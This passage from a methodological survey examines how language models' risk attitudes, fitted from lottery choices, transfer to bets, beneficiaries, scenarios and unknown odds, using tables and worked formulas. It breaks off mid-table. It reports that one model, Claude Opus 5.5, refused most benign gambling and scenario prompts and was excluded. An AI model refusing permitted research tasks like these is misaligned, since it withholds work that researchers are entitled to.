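### Choosing for someone else

In another set of prompts, the model played the 20-token game for itself, for a human or for another AI. When it played for someone else, it had to estimate the beneficiary's preferences. The table gives the certainty equivalents.

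| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

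Five models reliably distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were most cautious when playing for a human. Kimi had the largest gap, with an r of about 0.06 when it played for itself and 0.27 when it played for a human. A price of 40 cents would therefore imply a credence of 0.42 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

Kimi may have expected the person to dislike risk, in which case the r of 0.27 describes its belief about people rather than its own attitude. That value would still be the right one for correcting a bet that Kimi places for a user, as long as the betting prompt also includes an instruction to consider the user's preferences.

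### Changing what the tokens buy

The researchers then told the models what their tokens would determine. For an AI beneficiary, the tokens set either how many extra GPU cores it would receive or how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons that met the researchers' quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount.

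Opus 5 again changed the most. When it played for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens with GPU cores and by 1.06 with steering. Adding money for a human changed its certainty equivalent by only 0.10, perhaps because Opus 5 was already cautious in that case. Gemini didn't respond to GPU cores or steering, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens when a human would receive money. GPT-5.6 didn't respond to any of the consequences.

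These shifts could reflect the diminishing value of extra cores or steering rather than a change in risk attitude. The prompts gave no exchange rate for either, so a researcher can't tell how much the model valued each extra token.

Mikaelson and colleagues also report that the effects of beneficiary and payoff add up. Switching from the model's own tokens to a human's tokens lowered Gemini's certainty equivalent by 0.39, and attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06. But this sum would hold for any data, since the second step starts where the first one ends. To test for an interaction, they would have needed to offer the same money to the model itself, but they offered it only to the human.

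Other comparisons do suggest that payoff and beneficiary interact. Sonnet 5 treated itself and another AI alike when the tokens had no consequence, but was 0.22 tokens more cautious for the other AI when the tokens bought GPU cores. A researcher therefore shouldn't predict r for a new combination by adding the two effects measured separately.

### Realistic decisions

The benchmark also includes 13 short scenarios. Six are about human affairs such as medicine, farming and pensions, and seven are about an AI system's resources or standing. To separate the effect of the story from that of the numbers, the researchers first gave each model 16 gambles without a story and used the results to predict its choices in the scenarios. They measured the certainty equivalent on a scale from the worst payoff (0) to the best (1), where 0.5 is risk neutral.

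After this adjustment, the scenarios did not reliably change Sonnet 5's risk attitude. GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek became more cautious in only one scenario, in which they chose a fund for teachers' pensions. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13. Its largest shifts were 0.44 in a scenario about how many decisions it could make without human review and 0.31 in one about its number of users. In the token game, the largest effect of a consequence on Opus 5 was only about 0.06 on the same scale.

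In one version of the autonomy scenario, Opus 5 chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without review rather than take an even chance of 80 or 10. If we treated autonomy like money, this choice would imply an r of about 3 or more. But Opus 5 explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that review catches its errors. If this explanation is right, the r value doesn't measure risk aversion, and using it to correct a bet would be a mistake.

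Llama moved in the other direction, from cautious in gambles without a story to close to risk neutral in nearly all the scenarios and token games. Llama and Kimi were also closer to risk neutral when the same gamble was in tokens rather than dollars. For these two models, even changing the currency between the lottery block and the betting block could bias the inferred credence.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many prompts that the researchers excluded it. When tokens had no further consequence, it refused every prompt about its own tokens and 69 per cent of the equivalent prompts about a human's. It also refused 70 per cent of the AI scenarios and 33 per cent of the human scenarios. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each received roughly 18,000 prompts and refused none.

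Dropping refusals and fitting r to the remaining answers could bias the estimate. If a model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have rejected the gamble, it will look less cautious than it is. Researchers should report refusals for each type of prompt and check whether they vary with the sure amount.

### Are newer models just calculating?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models have steadier risk attitudes because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one. This calculation leads to the same risk-neutral choice however the question is worded. Earlier OpenAI models were also closer to risk neutral when they saw all the choices together or could explain their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

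To test the idea, the researchers had other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, and behind a sample of choices of the option with the higher one. When older models chose the lower-value option, their reasoning usually stated the expected value. Most models stated it in at least 93 per cent of these choices, and arithmetic errors rarely explained the result. Newer models were more likely to ignore the story. Among choices that followed expected value, the share whose reasoning ignored the story rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

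This supports the explanation, although a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its choice. The high-stakes results fit less well, because all four frontier models became more cautious as the amounts grew, even though the prompt told them the expected value. At most, the newer models follow expected value in some kinds of question.

A model's risk attitude can also be stable without being risk neutral. When the bad outcome would close a bridge or get a bank seized, models gave up expected value to avoid it, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their answers. The researchers think a model is stable whenever the scenario leaves only one obvious rule to follow.

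The choices of a model that maximizes expected value depend on which quantity it averages. The pension scenario offered an even chance of a 12 or a 2 per cent annual return for ten years. The average annual return is 7 per cent, but the average final value is about 2.16 times the original investment, equivalent to a sure return of 8 per cent a year. A model that maximized expected final wealth would therefore choose the gamble over a sure 7.5 per cent a year, and a researcher who measured payoffs in annual returns would call it risk seeking.

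If a model that maximizes expected value in lotteries also does so when it bets, its bets need no correction for risk aversion. But its lottery choices may show only that it can multiply the numbers in the prompt. A bet on an election doesn't come with a probability, so the model might estimate one and do the same calculation, or it might rely on a general sense that sure money is safer. The lottery result would apply to the bet only in the first case.

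Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, came closer to this situation by replacing stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes. For example, a prompt might show that an option had paid $100 in 15 of 20 earlier trials. They tested 20 models on three pairs of options. When prompts stated the probabilities instead, the choices of leading reasoning models closely matched those of an expected-value maximizer, and the order of the options made little difference. The choices of conversational models matched much less closely.

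When lotteries were presented as lists of outcomes, all the leading models moved away from expected value, moderately for most reasoning models and dramatically for conversational ones. For a conversational model, this is a strong reason not to apply an r estimated from lotteries with stated odds to bets without stated odds. The result for reasoning models is more encouraging, but a model can recover a probability of 0.75 by counting the 15 successes in a list, which it can't do for an election.

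Reasoning models often have a small r when it is estimated from lottery choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that Qwen3, with its thinking mode on, valued gains almost in proportion to their size and took stated probabilities nearly at face value. We would expect this both from a model with no aversion to risk and from one that treats a lottery as an arithmetic exercise.

### What a shift in r costs

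We can calculate how much uncertainty these shifts add to an inferred credence. For a sure price c, the rate at which the inferred credence changes with r is

dπ/dr = −ln(c) × π.

At a price of 0.40 and an r of 0.5, the credence is 0.63 and changes with r at a rate of 0.916 × 0.63, or about 0.58. If r varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.2, that alone gives the credence a standard deviation of about 0.12. A researcher who uses an r estimated in another domain should therefore allow for values of r from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which give credences from 0.44 to 0.91.

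More lottery choices in the original domain make the estimate of r more precise there, but they can't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from applying the estimate to another domain. The usual standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, so it will be far too small.

Under the quadratic scoring rule, the same variation in r adds much less spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for a report of 0.70.

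A standard deviation of 0.2 isn't extreme, since changing the beneficiary moved Kimi's r by about that much, and raising the stakes moved r by 0.6 or more for the four frontier models. A study of older models found a much larger effect of language for GPT-4o. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (June 2025), Song, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to play survey respondents from several cities. For respondents from Nanjing, GPT-4o's fitted r was 0.36 with English prompts and 0.95 with Chinese ones. A price of 40 cents would imply a credence of 0.55 with the first value and 0.96 with the second. The r for o1-mini barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.25.

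### Stable rankings and unstable values

Some studies find more consistency across tasks, but mostly in which models are more cautious than others. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone through wind, assign urgency levels to patients and invest money. The models rated the risk in each case from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly each model acted at a given rating. Five models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

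The perfect agreement depends on excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was 0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. The models rated the drone's risk after each flight, so the rating may partly reflect how the flight went.

Even if models kept the same order of risk attitudes across domains, that order wouldn't be enough to correct a bet for risk attitude. Suppose two models have r values of 0.1 and 0.3 in one domain and 0.5 and 0.7 in another. Their order is the same, but using the first domain's values in the second would badly understate both models' credences. Sun, Min and colleagues found that the models' decision thresholds varied between tasks.

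Results from poker are similar. Rong, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) found in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45 per cent of hands, while the most cautious models entered about 20 per cent. Most models entered fewer hands when the compulsory bets rose or their stack of chips shrank, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Good poker strategy depends on stack size, so these changes may reflect the models' strategy as much as their attitudes to risk.

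### Measuring r where the bets are

The most direct remedy is to write the lotteries in the same domain and wording as the bets. If the betting prompt asks a model to advise a hospital on a payment that depends on a diagnosis, the lottery prompt should use the same hospital, role and range of payments, with stated odds in place of the diagnosis. The researcher should also use the same answer format and reasoning setting for both prompts and show the options in both orders.

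A researcher with bets in several domains can fit a separate r_d for each domain d. Each domain's lotteries identify its r_d, which corrects only that domain's bets. The sure amounts have to vary enough within each domain to show where the model switches. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023) similarly relies on independent variation in prices to analyze people's separate risk preferences in two contexts.

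Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, offer a way to decide whether two kinds of payoff need separate treatment. They cite evidence that people's risk attitudes are imperfectly correlated across insurance markets. Their theory separates a person's attitude to risk in a domain from the value of the prizes by comparing gambles whose prizes the person would value equally if they were certain.

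Suppose a model values 10 GPU cores the same as $1,000 and 30 cores the same as $2,000. Under expected utility, it must then value an even chance of 10 or 30 cores the same as an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. If it prefers the dollar gamble, it is more averse to risk in cores than in dollars, and the diminishing value of cores can't explain the difference. This comparison would help interpret the shifts in the token game.

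Dillenberger and Lu's full criterion also checks whether an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries stays indifferent when the researcher mixes both with a third prize. If the prizes pass, they belong to the same domain, and an estimate from one context can predict choices in the other. Because all these lotteries have known probabilities, a pass could justify using an estimate from tokens to predict choices over dollars, but not using one from stated odds to predict choices with unstated odds.

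Fitting every domain separately has a drawback when each has only a few lotteries, because the estimates will be noisy. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) describes the standard choices for data from several people, which also apply to domains. Complete pooling combines all the data and fits one value, no pooling fits each group alone, and partial pooling uses a hierarchical model between these extremes. Here, partial pooling treats the domain values as draws from a common distribution:

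r_d ~ Normal(m, s²),

where m is the average across domains and s is their standard deviation. If a domain's own lotteries give an estimate with standard error e, the pooled estimate is approximately

w × (own estimate) + (1−w) × m, with w = s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose m is 0.4, s is 0.2, and the medical lotteries give an r of 0.8 with a standard error e of 0.2. The weight w is then one half, so the pooled estimate of r is 0.6. With this estimate, a price of 40 cents for a medical bet gives a credence of 0.69. The same price would give 0.83 using the medical lotteries alone and 0.58 using the average m. With many more medical lotteries, e would shrink and the pooled estimate would move towards 0.8.

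Economists already use such models for people. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) pulls individual estimates towards the group average to reduce overfitting, and *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) lets risk aversion vary between people and experimental conditions. The same structure could include several language models, with an average for each model and a shift for each domain. Stable rankings across tasks would make that structure more plausible.

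Partial pooling also helps in a domain with no lotteries. The best guess for r is then m, and the spread s contributes to the uncertainty in the credence. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.2, this contribution is the standard deviation of 0.12 calculated above.

The method works poorly if the domains don't resemble draws from one distribution. For example, it would pull Opus 5's extreme answer about autonomy towards its answers about tokens, although the model seems to have been answering a different question. With only three or four domains, the estimate of s will also be very uncertain. A researcher should therefore try several plausible values of s and report how much the credence changes.

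The same approach can represent a change in r between the lotteries and the bets. If the bets use r_d + δ, where δ is the shift caused by leaving out the probability, the credence behind a sure price becomes c^(1−r_d−δ). Ordinary bets can't identify both δ and the credence, so the researcher has to assume a range for δ or estimate it from bets with a known but unstated probability, such as Helzner's urn gambles with complete ball counts.

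## Whether lottery choices predict risk-taking in other tasks

Correcting a bet for risk attitude would be easier if a model's lottery choices predicted how it takes risks in general. Three 2026 studies tested whether a model's preferences or attitudes carry over from one task to another. In the first, lottery choices didn't predict how risky a model's advice was. In the second, most models kept the same order from most to least cautious across three tasks. In the third, preferences fitted in one game helped to predict choices in another, but preferences fitted to standard choice tests often didn't. These results seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things, and none directly tested whether an r fitted to lotteries also applies to bets.

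### Surveys, lotteries and advice

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) compared surveys, lotteries and written dilemmas. They tested 54 models from six companies and analysed the answers of 547 people.

In the main survey, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do 30 things, such as take a skydiving class. The lotteries offered a choice between a sure payment and a chance of a prize. The prize was $10 for people, and $10, $1,000, $10 million or $1 billion for models.

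The dilemmas came from 254 of the participants, who each described two risky decisions in their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Every model wrote advice on them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which of two answers was riskier. To measure which advice they preferred, the models also compared answers by Grok 4.20, a relatively bold model, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a relatively cautious one.

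The researchers excluded models that scored below 95 per cent on basic questions about decisions under risk or answered repeated questions too inconsistently. This left 29 of the 54 models, so the results describe the more capable and consistent ones. They also excluded 293 of the 840 human participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks or apparently using AI to write.

The table shows correlations across the 29 models, which we calculated from their published scores, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

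| Predictor | Riskiness of the advice a model gave | Preference for riskier advice |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.39 (0.03 to 0.66) | 0.53 (0.20 to 0.75) |
| Lotteries with large prizes | −0.20 (−0.52 to 0.18) | −0.21 (−0.53 to 0.17) |

Models that gave bolder survey answers tended to give and prefer riskier advice, but models that were bolder in the lotteries did not. Boldness in the survey was almost unrelated to boldness in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.03 (−0.34 to 0.40).

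The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when ten came from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. If we compare each model only with others from the same company, the correlation between survey scores and advice is about 0.34, which is no longer clearly different from zero. The effect is also small. Each extra point on the survey raised the chance of recommending the riskier option by about five percentage points, and the models' survey scores differed by at most 1.3 points.

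People showed a similar but weaker pattern. Their survey answers predicted which advice they preferred, with a correlation of about 0.13, but not how risky their advice to others was. Their lottery choices predicted neither.

The next table gives the scores of five models. A lottery score of −0.43 means the model's certainty equivalents were on average 43 per cent below the expected values. The advice score is centred on zero, and a higher number means riskier advice.

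| Model | Survey (1 to 7) | Advice given | Large lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.34 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.08 | 0.25 | −0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.37 | −0.68 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.27 | 0.04 | −0.42 |

Most Claude models looked tolerant of risk on the survey and averse to it in the lotteries. Opus 5 gave whitewater rafting at high water a 5 out of 7, but it recommended a sure $30,000 over a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. It explained that the user couldn't repeat the gamble often enough for the average to matter. Fish and colleagues suggest that the survey may measure openness to experience while the lotteries measure financial caution. But they found a similar mismatch using only the survey's financial questions, which counts against this explanation.

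Choices between lotteries with $10 prizes could hardly have predicted risk-taking in other tasks, because 14 of the 29 models scored exactly as an agent that maximizes expected value would. The large lotteries are a fairer test, since the models' scores on them ranged from −0.51 to −0.05.

A likely reason the lotteries failed to predict the advice is that the dilemmas don't state probabilities. A model might recommend a career change because it tolerates risk or because it thinks the change will probably succeed, so two models with the same r could give very different advice. The survey has the same ambiguity, since a model may be willing to go rafting because it considers rafting safe, and this may be part of why the survey predicted the advice better. Who the choice was for doesn't explain the lotteries' failure, because the lottery prompts also asked the model to advise a user, while the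 survey asked about the model's own preferences.

The result is therefore evidence against using lottery choices to predict how a model will advise people. It is much weaker evidence against using them to predict how a model will bet, because bets are far more similar to lotteries. Both offer a choice between a sure amount and a chance of a money prize, and the only difference is that a bet does not state the probability.

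### A curve from perceived danger to action

Sun, Min and colleagues use drone, triage and investment tasks to compare how boldly models act when they give a situation the same danger rating, which avoids the ambiguity in the advice.

The researchers sort the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. In the investment task, for example, the categories depend mainly on how much money the model puts into the most volatile asset. For each model, they then fit a curve E(x), the expected category when the model's danger rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is x. Their measure of risk attitude is the area under this curve:

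A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

Suppose two models both choose category 5 at low ratings and category 1 at high ones, but the first switches at a rating of 0.3 and the second at 0.6. The area under the first model's curve is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, and the area under the second's is 3.4. The second model is bolder because it tolerates more perceived danger. The first model might also act more boldly if it saw less danger in a particular patient, but it would move to a different point on the same curve. The area would stay the same, so it separates attitude from belief without a lottery block.

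The method has the same weakness as fitting a model's costs from its stated probabilities, because it assumes the model's reports are accurate. If the second model's ratings were only half its actual estimates of the danger, it would switch at a reported rating of 0.3 and look as cautious as the first. If it halved its ratings in every task, its rank would also stay the same across tasks. Stable ranks may therefore partly reflect how models use the rating scale. A danger rating is also not a probability, since it may also include how bad the outcome would be.

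The perfect agreement among five models depends on excluding Grok 4, as the previous section described, but it would still be unlikely by chance. The triage and investment tasks ranked all six models identically. If the drone task had ranked them at random, its ranking would have had about a 4 per cent chance of matching that order after one model was removed.

Grok 4's inconsistency in triage also gave some independent reason to doubt its scores. Only 66 per cent of its decisions fell into the category it chose most often for similar danger ratings, compared with at least 91 per cent for every other model. However, unlike Fish and colleagues, Sun, Min and colleagues didn't apply a reliability threshold to all the models.

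The models ranked differently across tasks by the steepness of their curves, which shows how strongly a model responds to perceived danger. In a joint fit, choice noise would affect this steepness, so the change in ranking is another reason to estimate noise separately in lotteries and bets.

The area also cannot be converted to r, and the same area can reflect different levels of caution in different tasks. For example, category 3 is a moderate portfolio in one task and an urgent but stable patient in another, and the method does not ensure that these are equally cautious.

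### Preferences carried from one game to another

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, uses the method closest to joint estimation. The researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, play three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt described. In one game, players contributed to a shared fund. In another, they risked losing their remaining tokens if their combined contributions were too small. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out.

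The researchers assumed that a model's utility depends on its own payoff X, the partner's payoff Y and an environmental outcome E:

U = {m × [(1−a)X + aY] − q × |X−Y| + e × E} / 10.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, q is the dislike of inequality and e is the weight on the environment. The researchers fitted these four parameters along with five others for imperfect choice, including noise, limited planning and a tendency to repeat the last action. They used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting them.

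In most cases, the transferred parameters predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as an imaginary agent that perfectly followed the preferences in the model's persona instructions. They also always gave the observed choices a higher probability than the imaginary agent did, but this was easy to achieve because that agent almost never made mistakes.

Abels and colleagues also fitted the same utility function to 15 tests of one-off choices, most of them adapted from established experiments with people. When the prompt included no persona, the fits to these tests gave the partner's payoff roughly as much weight as the model's own, for all three models. In the games, the partner's share of the weight was close to zero. Planning ahead can't explain the whole gap, because the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left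 to plan for.

The gap in the partner's share appeared without personas, but the researchers tested transfer between games using 23 personas. A model told to care only about the environment may act similarly in two games because both prompts contain that instruction, so the transfer result is weaker evidence about the preferences a model has by default. Without personas, the partner's share was close to zero in both games, but the weight on the environment differed between them.

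The study also can't show whether r carries over, because its utility function is linear in money and so has no r. Any risk aversion would have to appear in another parameter. For example, suppose each player has 10 tokens, a total contribution of 10 prevents any loss, and the partner gives 5. If the model also gives 5, it keeps 5 for certain. If it gives nothing, it has an even chance of keeping 10 or losing everything. Both options average 5 tokens, so a risk-neutral model that cared only about its own tokens would be indifferent. A risk-averse model would give 5, but in the fit that choice would have to be attributed to concern for the partner or the environment, or to one of the parameters for imperfect choice.

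This might help explain why all three models seemed to care more about the environment in this game than in the shared-resource game. Researchers could check this by adding a curvature parameter to the utility function and including some lotteries without a partner.

### A stable ranking is not an equal r

A correction needs r to be the same in both blocks. A stable ranking or a high correlation doesn't guarantee that, and a low correlation doesn't rule it out.

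Suppose every model's r in bets is exactly 0.2 plus half its r in lotteries. The correlation is then perfect, but a model that is risk neutral in lotteries has an r of 0.2 in bets. If it prices a $1 ticket at 40 cents, its credence is 0.48, but using its lottery r of 0 would give an estimate of 0.40. A researcher could make the right correction if they knew the relationship between the two r values, but they couldn't learn it from the correlation alone.

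If every model has an r between 0 and 0.05 in both blocks, measurement error could hide any correlation between the blocks, but using the lottery r to correct the bets would do almost no harm. The correction can therefore work even if lottery choices don't predict which models take more risks in other tasks, especially for models close to risk neutrality.

*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) estimated loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, from both risky choices and portfolio behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.42 between the two. This suggests that the two tasks share something, but the same caution applies, because the correlation would not change if every portfolio estimate were twice as large.

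Experiments that change models' internal activity also cast doubt on a general risk attitude. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of four small open models as the models played a card game and a balloon game. In both games, a player can keep pursuing a larger reward at a growing risk of loss. The researchers found patterns of activity that distinguished a model's bolder choices from its more cautious ones in one game, then strengthened or weakened those patterns. The effect on the other game was only 7 per cent as large as the effect on the game where the patterns were found, with a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 13 per cent.

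Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' survey answers in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't reliably change their behaviour in any of 40 tests. Models with bolder survey answers may give bolder advice, but making one model's survey answers bolder doesn't necessarily change how it acts.

The effect between games may be weak partly because a pattern from the card game could represent turning over more cards rather than accepting more risk. Bets and lotteries about the same amounts of money should have more in common. But Mikaelson and colleagues found that changes to the prompt can shift r even within one lottery format, so r may still differ between similar tasks.

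### Predicting bets the fit has not seen

To test this directly, a researcher could fit r to a model's lottery choices and use it to predict the model's bets on events whose frequency the researcher knows. The prompt would describe each event without stating its probability. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if two ordinary dice total nine or more, which happens in 10 of 36 cases. The researcher would also ask for the probability in a separate conversation to check that the model can work it out.

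If the lotteries give r = 0.3, the predicted price is

$100 × (10/36)^(1/0.7) ≈ $16.

A model that values the bet at its average payoff would instead give a price of about $28. Applying the lottery r to that price would produce a credence of 0.41, although the true probability is 0.28. The researcher would notice this error because they know the true probability, but in a bet on an election it would look like an unusual belief.

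The full test would use many events with probabilities from near 0 to near 1, and the researcher would fix r before looking at any of the bets. They could then compare how well three values of r predict the same held-out bets:

- the r fitted to the lotteries
- an r of 0, which assumes risk neutrality
- an r fitted to a separate set of bets.

The transfer assumption passes if the r fitted to lotteries predicts choices on other bets about as well as the r fitted to those bets, and better than risk neutrality. If the r fitted to the other bets predicts clearly better, the difference between the two values shows how far the attitude shifted. If all three predict equally well, the model may be so close to risk neutral that the correction hardly matters, or the data may be too noisy to tell. The researcher should also let noise differ between the blocks.

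Testing the fit on more lotteries would not be enough to show that it predicts risk-taking in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted held-out choices in the same format, but they did not predict how well the models worked for each outcome.

Using several probabilities also tests whether a single r can describe the bets. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) had people and models bet points on the more common of two colours, with the proportions shown. People raised their stakes as the odds improved, but two of the models staked around 90 per cent at every level. If a losing bet loses as many points as a winning one gains, and the power function applies to total points, this stake implies an r of about 0.14 when the odds are 6 to 4 and 0.75 when they are 9 to 1. No single r fits both, unless 90 per cent was close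 to the largest stake allowed, in which case a nearly risk-neutral model would stake that much every time. Asking instead for the sure price the model puts on a bet avoids this problem.

In the experiment by Antoniou and colleagues, students who bet on boxes of dice didn't clearly pass a test of this kind, but that may be because they applied Bayes's rule badly. With a language model, it is therefore better to start with events whose probabilities can be worked out by simple counting.

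Passing a test with dice would support the correction mainly for bets where the model can calculate the odds. Researchers could also test it with bets on events that are closer to elections than dice are, such as rain on a particular date in a city with long weather records. The model's credence might differ from the recorded frequency for any one date, so they would need to test the predictions over many dates and cities.

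## Bets on unknown odds and on complementary events

The fitted r can miss part of the model's attitude to a bet, even when both blocks use the same wording, currency and stakes. Many people dislike unknown odds in themselves, and a lottery block can't measure this ambiguity aversion because its prompts state every probability. One way to look for it is to have the model price a bet on an event and a bet on its complement, which is the event not happening.

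### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example of a bet on unknown odds in 1961. In the version by Einhorn and Hogarth that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a probability of one half in both. But many prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they bet on.

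No single credence explains this preference. Let π be a person's credence that a ball from the unknown urn is red. If the prizes are equal, an expected utility maximizer who strictly prefers the known urn for a bet on red must have π below 0.5. If they also strictly prefer the known urn for a bet on black, 1 − π must be below 0.5, so π must be above 0.5. Utility curvature can't explain the preference either, because every bet pays either the same prize or nothing.

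Maxmin expected utility is one theory that does explain it. Under this theory, an agent considers a range of probabilities and values each bet at the worst of them. Suppose a risk-neutral agent thinks that between 40 and 60 per cent of the balls are red. It values a $1 ticket on either colour at 40 cents, but would pay up to 50 cents for the same ticket on the known urn. A researcher who had found r = 0 in the lotteries would infer a credence of 0.40 in each colour.

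Ambiguity aversion varies a lot between people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. The choices were as consistent with expected utility as those in a matching experiment with known odds, and ambiguity aversion was mild on average. But a model that allows for ambiguity aversion was the better fit for 43 per cent of the people, while a model with one fixed probability for each state was the better fit for 45 per cent. A researcher therefore can't correct everyone's bets by the same amount.

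### Language models and the unknown urn

*Sparks of Rationality* tested open-weight models, most of them small, on a version of Ellsberg's choice. In a typical prompt, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and a red ball from either urn paid $30. The researchers varied the prize and randomized the order of the options. Most of the models, including versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo3-7B Instruct's choices depended mostly on the order of the options, which at first made it seem to have no preference.

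The Qwen3-4B result is the most relevant to joint estimation. With reasoning turned on, the model was close to risk neutral in lotteries with stated odds, yet it strongly favoured the known urn. A researcher looking only at its lottery choices would have had no reason to correct its bets for risk attitude. The preference for the known urn was also easy to change. Telling the model to act sad strengthened it slightly, while adding a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity weakened it.

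These prompts offered bets only on red, so a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would have made the same choices. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ruled this out by asking about bets on both red and black, with a $20 prize. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B 100 times each. In all 400 runs, the model chose the known urn for both colours.

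Other explanations remain possible. Each model answered both questions in a single response, so it may have repeated its first answer. The wording was also close to Ellsberg's example, and the models may have learned the usual human answer from their training data.

Neither study shows how strong the aversion is. The two urns offered equal prizes, so a model with a credence of 0.5 and no ambiguity aversion would be indifferent between them, and even a slight tendency to pick the better-described option could lead it to choose the known urn 100 per cent of the time. A researcher could measure the strength of the aversion by raising the unknown urn's prize until the model switches. If a risk-neutral model is indifferent between a $20 prize on the known urn and a $25 prize on the unknown one, it values the unknown bet as if the chance of winning were 0.40, which is 20 per cent below 0.5.

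No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known over unknown odds that Ellsberg described. The closest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who compared stated odds with lists of past outcomes, but a model can estimate the odds from such a list. Helzner used urn gambles that included unknown mixtures, but the fits had no separate parameter for ambiguity aversion.

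### Pricing both sides of an event

Suppose a model names a sure price c for a $1 ticket on an event and, in a separate conversation, a sure price c′ for a $1 ticket on its complement. The sure-price formula gives credences of c^(1−r) and c′^(1−r). Exactly one of the two tickets will pay, so coherent credences must add up to 1:

c^(1−r) + c′^(1−r) = 1.

If the two prices add up to less than $1, exactly one value of r between 0 and 1 solves this equation, because the left side rises steadily from c + c′ at r = 0 towards 2 as r approaches 1. A sum of exactly $1 implies risk neutrality, and a larger sum implies a negative r, or risk seeking.

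As a worked example, suppose both prices are 40 cents. Then 2 × 0.40^(1−r) = 1, so

r = 1 − ln(0.5)/ln(0.4) = 0.24,

and both credences are 0.50. If the lotteries had given r = 0.5, the corrected credences would be 0.63 each and would add up to 1.26. The researcher would know that something was wrong without knowing the true probability of the event.

The prices don't have to be equal. Prices of 60 and 20 cents give r = 0.27 and credences of 0.69 and 0.31. The method can therefore estimate both curvature and credence from bets alone, but it needs both prices. It is also fairly precise. If both 40-cent prices were wrong by one cent in the same direction, r would change by only about 0.02.

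### Other explanations for low prices

The equation assumes that the model maximizes expected utility and has coherent credences. Any two prices that add up to less than $1 produce some value of r, so a single pair can't test these assumptions. The table gives four explanations for prices of 60 and 20 cents. The last column shows the credence a researcher would infer from the 60-cent price alone, using an r fitted to lotteries.

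| Explanation | Credence in the event | Price of a known 50/50 ticket for $1 | Credence inferred from the 60 cents |
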